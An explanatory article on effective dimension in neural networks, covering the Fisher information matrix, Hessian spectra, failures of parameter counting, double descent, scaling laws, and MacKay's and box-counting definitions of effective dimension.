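# Does effective dimension predict how well neural networks generalise and train?

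## Generalisation, trainability and the Fisher information matrix

Effective dimension is a family of measures of the complexity of a statistical model, such as a neural network. The usual measure is the number of parameters, which are the weights adjusted in training. Effective dimension counts only the directions in parameter space along which changing the weights changes the model's predictions. Statisticians were using the idea for curve fitting by 1979, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. Maddox, Benton and Wilson argued in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) that it explains why very large networks predict well on new data. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues argued in *The power of quantum neural networks* (2020) that certain quantum neural networks, which are trainable circuits on a quantum computer, have a higher effective dimension than classical networks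 with the same number of parameters and train faster.

Effective dimension could predict how well a trained network performs on new data without predicting how the loss falls during training, or the reverse.

### Performance on new data and performance in training

Training uses a set of examples, each an input with its correct label, and a loss function that measures how far a prediction is from the label. The training loss is the average loss over those examples. The expected loss is the average over all the data the network might receive, assuming that new data come from the same source as the training data. Researchers can't calculate the expected loss exactly, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training.

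The generalisation gap is the expected loss minus the training loss, and it can be defined the same way for error rates. A classifier that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 9% of new images wrong has a gap of 8 percentage points. A classifier can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time on both sets, so its gap is zero. A measure that predicts the gap well can therefore be of little help in choosing a network, unless the networks being compared have similar training losses.

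A large gap usually signals overfitting, where the network has fitted chance features of its training sample along with the real pattern. The traditional explanation is that a model with more capacity, meaning a wider range of functions it can fit, can fit more of these chance features. By this account, modern networks look prone to overfitting because they are over-parameterised, which here means that they have more parameters than training examples. (The term has several stricter definitions.) For example, the image classifier VGG11 has 28 million parameters, and a typical training set for it has 50,000 images.

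Trainability is how low the training loss gets, and how fast, under a given optimiser and number of steps. Abbas and colleagues count one model as training faster than another if it reaches a lower training error after the same number of steps, and they compare only models with equal numbers of parameters and the same input and output sizes. A network can be trainable without generalising to new data. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) trained a network to zero loss on images with randomly shuffled labels, which contain no pattern that could carry over to new images.

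Abbas and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix to address both generalisation and trainability. They calculate their effective dimension from the matrix and base their argument about trainability on its eigenvalues.

### The Fisher matrix, for a coin and for a line

The Fisher information matrix (Fisher matrix for short) applies to models that output probabilities. Most networks fit this description. A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and one can read a network that outputs a single number as giving the centre of a bell curve. Write $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$, and $g$ for the gradient of the logarithm of this probability with respect to the parameters. The Fisher matrix is

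$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta)}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right].$$

To calculate the Fisher information matrix, we take an input, draw a label from the model's own predicted probabilities, and find the gradient of that label's log-probability. The gradient has one entry for each of the model's $d$ parameters, so multiplying every entry by itself and by every other entry gives a $d\times d$ matrix. The Fisher information matrix is the average of these matrices over many inputs and labels.

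A coin is the smallest example. Its one parameter $p$ is the probability of heads. The derivative of the log-probability is $1/p$ for heads and $-1/(1-p)$ for tails. Squaring each and weighting by how often it occurs gives

$$F(p)=p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The Fisher information about a coin's probability of heads, $p$, is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 when $p=0.99$. Raising $p$ by 0.005 hardly changes the predictions for a fair coin, but at $p=0.99$ it halves the chance of tails. The Fisher matrix measures this kind of sensitivity of predictions to parameters.

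Eigenvalues become interesting with two parameters. Take the line $y=wx+b$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient of the log-probability is the residual $y-wx-b$, divided by $\sigma^2$, times the vector $(x,1)$. The squared residual averages to $\sigma^2$ under the model, so

$$F=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}\overline{x^2} & \overline{x}\\ \overline{x} & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where bars denote averages over the inputs. Suppose that the inputs are 9, 10 and 11 and that $\sigma=1$. The eigenvalues are then about 101.7 and 0.0066. The large one belongs to a direction that raises the slope and, slightly, the intercept, so that every prediction shifts the same way. The small one belongs to a direction in which the intercept drops by about ten for each unit that the slope rises. The line pivots around its height at $x=10$, and the predictions at 9 and 11 barely move. An eigenvalue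 here is the average squared change in the predictions, in units of the noise variance, for a step of length one in its direction.

If all the inputs are exactly 10, the eigenvalues become 101 and 0. The matrix is then degenerate, meaning it has zero or nearly zero eigenvalues. The model still has two parameters, but the data can be used to estimate only one quantity, the height of the line at 10.

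For a general model, the standard measure of the change in predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A small step of length $\delta$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces a divergence of about $\tfrac12\lambda\delta^2$ between the old and new predictions.

The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix depend on how the model is parameterised. If we describe the coin by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the Fisher matrix becomes $p(1-p)$. The fair coin now has the larger value, 0.25 against about 0.01 for the biased coin, although neither coin has changed. Maddox and colleagues point out a similar dependence for the Hessian of a neural network, so they compare only models with the same parameterisation.

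### The Hessian, and when it equals the Fisher matrix

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It measures curvature, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from a minimum. Bauer and colleagues compare its eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters at their best setting, so a small eigenvalue corresponds to a soft spring.

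When the loss is the negative log-probability of the label, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both averages of the same second derivatives, as Martens (2014) explains in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*. The Hessian averages over the actual labels, while the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model. The Fisher matrix therefore equals the Hessian of the expected loss at a parameter setting where the model matches the true distribution, but the two can differ greatly elsewhere. For example, if a coin is fair and the model gives heads probability $p=0.9$, the Fisher matrix is 11.1 and the Hessian is 50.6.

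A neural network's Hessian also equals its Fisher matrix when the network fits the data perfectly. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part uses only first derivatives of the network's outputs, while the remainder multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the network's errors. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that for the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the Gauss–Newton part is exactly the Fisher matrix on the same inputs. The remainder shrinks as the errors shrink and is zero at a perfect fit.

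Researchers often rely on these results to substitute the Fisher matrix for the Hessian. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) does so on the condition that the network is at a local minimum and well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. However, Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, measured the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian and the remainder in VGG11, and found that the remainder was never negligible and was sometimes the larger of the two. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian came from the Gauss–Newton part, but most of the mass of small eigenvalues on the training data came from the remainder. Some eigenvalues of the Hessian were negative even after hundreds of passes through the data, which cannot happen with a Fisher matrix. The two matrices may therefore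 be similar in the few most sensitive directions but differ in the many insensitive ones.

### The empirical Fisher

A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", is often confused with the Fisher matrix. It has the same formula, but uses the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model. For the line above, the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual, so if the three data points lie exactly on the line, every entry is zero. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian still have eigenvalues of 101.7 and 0.0066.

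Kunstner and colleagues conclude that the empirical Fisher reliably approximates the true Fisher matrix only near a minimum, when the model can represent the true distribution and there is plenty of data relative to its capacity. Over-parameterised networks rarely meet the last condition. High accuracy does not guarantee a good approximation either. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was inaccurate for the models that could not represent the true distribution, even though these classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the model that could. Drawing one label per input from the model's predictions instead gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation.

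The term "empirical Fisher" is ambiguous, since statisticians often use it for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher matrix. Abbas and colleagues also use the term, but they draw the labels from the model, so their matrix is a legitimate estimate and Kunstner's criticism does not apply to it.

### What the spectrum of a trained network looks like

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) calculated exact Hessians for small networks and found that the eigenvalues formed a bulk concentrated around zero and a few large, isolated values. In a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) linked the two groups to different causes. The number of large eigenvalues rose roughly in step with the number of classes that a classifier with about 5,000 parameters had to separate. When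 they widened another network from 10 to 70 hidden units, using the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the large eigenvalues stayed where they were and the additional eigenvalues joined the bulk.

Part of the bulk comes from having more parameters than training examples. In a network with a single output, each example contributes one direction to the Gauss–Newton part, so with $M$ parameters and $N$ examples, at least $M-N$ of its eigenvalues are exactly zero. This can't fully explain the bulk, because Arjevani (2026) notes in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that it persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the Hessian of the expected loss, where the counting argument doesn't apply. Arjevani traces the bulk to hidden symmetries in a nearby, idealised version of the network, while others have modelled the Hessian as a random matrix. The cause is still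 debated.

The pattern also appears in larger networks, with qualifications. Papyan found it in VGG11, with about as many outliers as classes. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, studied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They found that the isolated large eigenvalues almost disappear in networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside the network. There is less evidence for language models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, saw clear outliers in a model with 160 million parameters. In a model with about 120 billion parameters, they found very large negative eigenvalues, but they did not know its training data and call that result only indicative.

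Most of this work concerns the Hessian, but Bauer and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum directly, for an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters and ten classes. It had about ten large eigenvalues, followed by a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues was close to $1/\lambda$. With that density, each tenfold range in the tail, such as 0.001 to 0.01, holds roughly the same number of eigenvalues. Tang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Hessian eigenvalues also decay smoothly, as a power of their rank, in both image and language models. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) tries to explain this finding. A smooth tail has no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest.

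Bauer's experiment with shuffled labels gives a first hint that the spectrum is related to generalisation. Training on the real labels moved moderate eigenvalues down into the tail. Training on the shuffled labels instead increased the number of moderate and large eigenvalues and left fewer of the smallest. Memorising noise seems to have constrained more directions in parameter space than learning a real pattern did, though the experiment covered only one network on one task.

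### Why flat directions should not count

If moving the parameters in some direction changes none of a network's predictions, that direction gives the network no extra way to fit noise in its data, so a measure of complexity need not count it. Maddox and colleagues found that, in their over-parameterised networks, moving along the flattest directions of the Hessian barely changed predictions on either training or test inputs. *Fisher Width* (2026) uses the same idea to bound the generalisation gap near a given parameter setting. The bound depends on the full number of parameters if all eigenvalues are equal, but on a much smaller number if a few eigenvalues dominate.

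The threshold for calling an eigenvalue "nearly zero" depends on the amount of data. In the line example with inputs of 9, 10 and 11, three data points leave a standard error of about 7 along the direction with eigenvalue 0.0066, so they barely constrain it. A million points spread over the same inputs cut the error to about 0.012, which makes the direction well determined.

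## Where counting parameters fails as a measure of complexity

Statisticians have traditionally judged a model's capacity by its number of parameters. On this view, test error should fall as parameters are added and then rise once the model starts to overfit, producing a U-shaped curve. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

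### Akaike's criterion and the VC dimension

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave the rule a mathematical form in 1974. His information criterion is one of several that Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, connect with the U-shaped curve. For a model with $d$ parameters and a maximised likelihood of $\hat L$, it is

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2d-2\log\hat L,$$

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. Dividing by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, turns this into the training loss plus $d/n$, if the loss is the negative log-probability of the label. Akaike's estimate of the generalisation gap is therefore $d/n$. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the gap should be about 0.01.

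The derivation assumes that there are many examples per parameter, that the model is close to the truth, and that the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks usually violate the first and last. For VGG11, with 28 million parameters and 50,000 images, the formula gives a gap of 560, even though guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only $\log 10\approx 2.3$.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis took a different approach, which doesn't assume that the model is close to the truth. Their measure, the VC dimension, applies to classifiers that give each point one of two labels. A class of classifiers "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. In general,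 flat boundaries in $m$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $m+1$. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out, this is also their number of parameters.

The VC dimension matters because it limits how many labellings a class can produce. Ten points have 1,024 possible labellings, but a straight line can produce at most 92 of them. If a line separates ten labelled points correctly, this is some evidence of a real pattern, since a line would fail on most random labellings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, once the number of points $n$ exceeds the VC dimension $v$, the number of achievable labellings grows only polynomially, while the number of possible labellings keeps doubling with each point. With high probability, the generalisation gap is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$.

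### A sine wave and a sum

The number of parameters and the VC dimension can be very different. For example, the classifier that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ has one parameter, $\omega$, but an infinite VC dimension.

We can see why by placing the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. We start with $\omega=\pi$ and add $10^i\pi$ for each point $10^{-i}$ that should be negative. For example, to label the first three points negative, positive and negative, we set $\omega=(1+10+1000)\pi=1011\pi$. At the three points, $\omega x$ is $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$. Sine repeats every $2\pi$, so the sines of these values equal $\sin 1.1\pi$, $\sin 0.11\pi$ and $\sin 1.011\pi$, which are negative, positive and negative as required. The same method works for any number of points and any labels.

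However, LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* shows that this recipe relies on choosing where the points are. If the points are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, no value of $\omega$ gives the labels positive, positive, negative, positive. The recipe also needs about one more digit of $\omega$ for each additional point, so the labels are effectively stored in the digits. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) extends this trick to a smooth one-parameter function that can approximate any dataset, including images and sound, to any precision. Counting the parameters of such a model ignores how much information each one holds.

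A parameter count can also be far too high. Maddox and colleagues mention a model whose prediction is just the sum of its parameters, $\theta_1+\dots+\theta_d$. For any $d$, this model can only predict a constant, and the least-squares fit is the average of the labels. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, every entry of its Fisher matrix is $1/\sigma^2$, so one eigenvalue is $d/\sigma^2$ and the other $d-1$ are zero. With 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, Akaike's formula gives a gap of 10, but the model behaves as if it had one parameter, which would give a gap of 0.01.

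The VC dimension is an accurate measure of complexity in both examples. It is infinite for the sine wave and 1 for the sum when we use the sum's sign as a classifier. However, replacing the parameter count with the VC dimension does not explain how real networks generalise.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the same networks on true labels and on random ones. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained small versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet, as well as fully connected networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. For the random-label runs, they replaced every training label with a random class but kept the images, architecture and optimiser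 settings the same. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images.

| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 0% | 18.00% | 0% | 89.88% |
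| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

With random labels, the networks memorised essentially the whole training set but did no better than chance on new images. A larger network, Inception V3, reached a training error of 4.8% on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 classes, although Zhang and colleagues had not tuned any settings for the task.

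A measure of complexity that depends only on the architecture, such as the VC dimension, has the same value for both Inception runs on CIFAR-10, so it can't explain why the gap was 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other. An upper bound on the gap based on such a measure may still be correct, but it must also hold for the random-label run, so it can't be much lower than 90 points. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on given inputs, has the same problem because the images were identical in the two runs. So does any average of the Fisher matrix over all parameter settings, such as the one Abbas and colleagues use, because the labels in a Fisher matrix come from the model rather than the data. A measure that explains the difference has to depend on the labels, perhaps through the weights the network learned from them.

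*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against the idea that a hidden limit on what these networks can fit makes them simpler than they look. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the training error on random labels would have been high. Explicit regularisation doesn't resolve the puzzle either. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights together reduced Inception's test error on the true labels from 14.25% to 10.95%, a modest improvement compared with the difference between true and random labels.

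Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorisation takes relatively few parameters. A network with one hidden layer and $2n+m$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $m$ numbers each. Their construction uses $m$ weights to project the inputs onto distinct points on a line, and $n$ thresholds to make one hidden unit switch on just before each input. Each unit affects only the inputs after its threshold, so we can choose the $n$ output weights one at a time, in order along the line, to get every label right. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, as in these experiments, the total is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

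In the same experiment, random labels increased the training time by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what makes networks easy to train must differ from what makes them generalise. If so, a measure that tracks ease of training may not predict the generalisation gap well.

Parameter counts predict the gap in the table poorly, even if we ignore the random labels. The smallest network has the largest gap. The largest network, with three hidden layers, has only about 5% more parameters than Inception, but its gap is more than three times as large.

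### Double descent

Those comparisons mix different architectures, so a fairer test of the classical rule is to enlarge a single architecture. When researchers do this, test error often falls, rises and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent, though Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back to work by Opper and others in 1989.

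Belkin and colleagues showed this failure most clearly in random feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training only sets the weights of the second. They trained the models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As they added features, test error first followed the traditional U-shape, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough weights to fit every training example and its classifications were useless. With more features, test error fell again and ended up below the bottom of the U.

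Their explanation is that, at the peak, essentially only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it relies on whatever features are available, including ones with little relation to the digits. With more features, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm, rescaled for the number of features, from about 695 to about 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve.

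A small norm can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a similar minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The norm may help predict test error when we add features of the same kind, but it is a poor predictor across different representations of the data.

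Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, using 4,000 MNIST images. The peak came at around 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. This matches a rule of thumb that fitting the data takes one parameter for each class of each example, and they estimate that by that rule ImageNet would require about a billion. However, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3, which has only about 24 million parameters, to 0.47% error on ImageNet's true labels. A likely reason is that Belkin's networks had to match a target number for every class, whereas a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine where the peak is.

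Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in more modern networks, including ResNet18, a convolutional network for images. They varied its width $k$, giving its four groups of layers $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ filters. The standard ResNet18 has $k=64$. They trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data, and in some runs added label noise by giving up to 20% of the training images a random incorrect label.

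On CIFAR-10 without label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found a plateau in test error instead of a peak. With label noise, the plateau became a peak, and more noise moved the peak towards wider networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked even without label noise. It also peaked in translation models without added noise, so the peak does not require mislabelled data. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that noise simply makes the data harder for the model to represent.

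Double descent shows that test error can either rise or fall as the number of parameters grows. Beyond the peak in test error, training error is close to zero, so the generalisation gap is almost equal to test error, and both shrink as parameters are added.

Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent within a single training run. With label noise, the test error of a wide enough ResNet18 fell, rose and fell again as training continued. The number of parameters was constant throughout, so it can't account for these changes.

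"Deep Double Descent" proposes replacing the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. Longer training increases it, while noisier labels reduce it. The paper hypothesises that test error behaves unusually when this number is close to the size of the training set. This would explain why more data can sometimes hurt. In some translation experiments, 4.5 times as many examples made test performance worse, because the larger training set brought the model closer to the peak in test error. The hypothesis is informal, as the paper gives no principled way to decide how close to zero the training error should be, or how wide the unusual region is. Measuring effective model complexity also requires training on datasets of different sizes, so it is not a quick way to predict performance.

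Researchers disagree about how much double descent matters in practice. It often disappears if training stops when test error is lowest, although Nakkiran and colleagues still saw it in ResNets on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Researchers also disagree about whether it contradicts the classical rule or only the use of parameter counts to measure complexity. Curth and colleagues argue that in non-neural models the U-shape returns once parameters are counted differently, and Maddox and colleagues report that effective dimension follows the second descent in neural networks.

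### What parameter counts do predict

Parameter counts are useful for predicting the loss of large language models. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law of the form

$$L(d,T)=E+\frac{A}{d^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{T^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $d$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In their fit, $\alpha$ was about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by about 21%.

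This doesn't contradict the failures above, because the law predicts the loss rather than the generalisation gap. Hoffmann's team trained their main model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Such a model sees most of its data only once, so its training loss is close to its loss on new text. The main obstacle is underfitting, which more parameters reduce.

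The law also holds only within a family of models that share an architecture, a type of data and a training recipe, and a different family needs different constants. In the table, CIFAR-10 networks of similar size had test errors from 14% to 48%, which shows how much these differences can matter.

It is unclear which parameters to count in a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers consist of many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

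Neither the total number of parameters nor the number of active ones is enough to predict the loss. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) predict it from the number of active parameters, the amount of data and the number of experts. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar and colleagues (2025) found that the best proportion of inactive parameters depends on the model's total size and the training compute available.

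### Is this peculiar to deep learning?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson disagrees, arguing that generalisation in deep learning is neither especially mysterious nor unique to neural networks, and that decades-old theories can explain it.

Wilson gives the example of a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty that increases with the power of $x$. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but if the data come from a simple curve, the penalty makes it use mainly the low powers, and it predicts well. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the model can represent almost any function but the penalty favours simple ones. Wilson also repeats the experiment of Zhang and colleagues with partly random labels, using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that is not a neural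 network. It fits the noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well, with performance declining steadily as more labels are wrong.

The formal part of the argument uses a bound that depends on which function the training selects, rather than on how many functions the model could represent. Before seeing the data, assign each possible function $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

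$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If the prior $P$ gives more weight to functions with shorter descriptions, $\log\frac{1}{P(h)}$ is roughly $C\log 2$ for a network that compresses to $C$ bits. For a network that fits the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound on the error is about 26% with $\delta=0.05$. If we instead store all of Inception's 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each, the bound is about 19, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

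This measure also passes the random-label test. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them can't compress to much less than that, so the bound on its error rate is above 1 and correctly guarantees nothing. Real labels have patterns that allow a much shorter description. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that limits a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% error on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence. Some recent bounds of this kind become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training.

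This is a good answer to the claim that no measure makes large networks simple, but it only partly explains why training finds simple solutions. Wilson suggests that adding parameters increases the volume of flat regions faster than the volume of solutions that overfit. In support, Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who picked weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained in the usual way, which suggests that the optimiser is not the main reason they generalise. Wilson still describes the stronger tendency of larger networks towards compressible solutions as an open question.

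Wilson uses the effective dimension of the Hessian to make this account intuitive. Some bounds on the generalisation gap include effective dimension, but it is not itself a bound. Wilson accepts that flatness is only one factor in generalisation.

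## How effective dimension is defined and calculated

Researchers have proposed several formulas that turn the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix or the Hessian into an effective number of parameters. These formulas can give different values even for a tiny model. For example, a model with four parameters, whose Fisher matrix has eigenvalues 3.6, 0.36, 0.036 and 0.004 at every parameter setting, has an effective dimension anywhere from 1.11 to 4, depending on the formula.

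These formulas all concern directions in parameter space. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) instead uses "effective dimension" to mean the number of directions in which a network's activations (its internal signals) vary across inputs.

### The rank, and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue

The simplest measure is the rank of the Fisher matrix, which is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. The four-parameter model has rank 4. The line from earlier has rank 2 if its inputs are 9, 10 and 11, and rank 1 if they are all 10.

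The rank gives an eigenvalue of 0.004 the same weight as one of 3.6. It is also hard to calculate reliably, because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. In the classical networks that Abbas and colleagues studied in 2020, most eigenvalues were around $10^{-14}$, too small to distinguish from zero. In *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020) make the more basic objection that measures like the rank are natural with unlimited data but ignore the finite size of a real sample.

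Another option is to divide the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, by the largest eigenvalue:

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

*Fisher Width* calls this the "effective Fisher dimension", although mathematicians already knew it as the stable rank of the matrix's square root. It equals $d$ if all the eigenvalues are equal, and it never exceeds the rank. For the four-parameter model it is $4/3.6\approx 1.11$.

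This ratio is very sensitive to the largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue were 36 instead of 3.6, the ratio would fall to 1.01, even though the other three directions would be unchanged. Like the rank, the ratio doesn't depend on the amount of data. A million examples might determine all four directions well, but the ratio would still be 1.11.

### MacKay's curvature-based measure

MacKay's measure depends on a constant $z>0$, which sets how large an eigenvalue has to be to count:

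$$N_{\text{eff}}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

An eigenvalue much larger than $z$ adds almost 1 to the sum, one equal to $z$ adds a half, and one much smaller than $z$ adds almost nothing. With $z=0.1$, the eigenvalues of the four-parameter model add 0.97, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.04, for a total of 2.06.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior distribution describes what we believe about the parameters before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution describes what we believe afterwards. Consider linear regression with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of $\alpha^2$ for each parameter. Let $\lambda_i$ be an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, summed over the training examples. The data reduce the variance in the corresponding direction from $\alpha^2$ to $1/(\lambda_i+\alpha^{-2})$. As a fraction of the prior variance, the reduction is

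$$\frac{\alpha^2-\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\alpha^{-2}}}{\alpha^2}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha^{-2}}.$$

If we set $z=\alpha^{-2}$ and sum over the directions, we get MacKay's measure. Maddox and colleagues describe it as the number of parameters that the data have determined.

In the line example, suppose the prior variance is 1, so $z=1$. With one data point at each of 9, 10 and 11, the effective dimension is 1.02, because three points barely constrain how the line pivots. With a million points spread over the same inputs, it is 2.00.

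In this derivation, the eigenvalues grow with the number of examples because the loss is a sum. Many researchers average the loss instead, which divides every eigenvalue by $n$. To get the same value, they must also divide $z$ by $n$. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention and an equivalent $z$.

MacKay approximated a neural network's posterior, which isn't Gaussian, with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's inverse covariance matrix is the Hessian of the training loss plus a term from the prior. The approximation works if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, but Papyan found that the Hessians of real networks often have some. With $z=0.1$, an eigenvalue of $-0.05$ adds $-1$ to the sum, and an eigenvalue of $-0.1$ makes the formula divide by zero.

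### Counting boxes

The Fisher effective dimension has a different origin. Berezniuk and colleagues start from the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that allows the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Under this principle, the complexity of a model with $n$ observations is approximately

$$\frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi}+\log\int_\Theta\sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

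where $\Theta$ is the space of possible parameter settings. The first term depends on the number of parameters. The second depends on the volume of the parameter space, if we measure distances by how much the predictions change. (If the Fisher matrix is degenerate everywhere, the second term is minus infinity, and the learning coefficient takes the place of $d/2$.)

The two terms add up to the logarithm of the volume that the parameter space has when we stretch every length in it by a factor of $\sqrt{n/2\pi}$. Berezniuk and colleagues define effective dimension as the dimension that this stretched space appears to have.

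They measure it by counting boxes. If we cover a line of length 1 with boxes of side $\varepsilon$, we need about $1/\varepsilon$ of them, while a square of side 1 needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$. In general, if a shape needs $N(\varepsilon)$ boxes, its dimension is

$$\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Mathematicians usually take the limit as the box size goes to zero. Berezniuk and colleagues stop at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\pi/n}$, because $n$ observations can only determine a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$. Smaller boxes would separate parameter settings that are too close to distinguish with $n$ observations.

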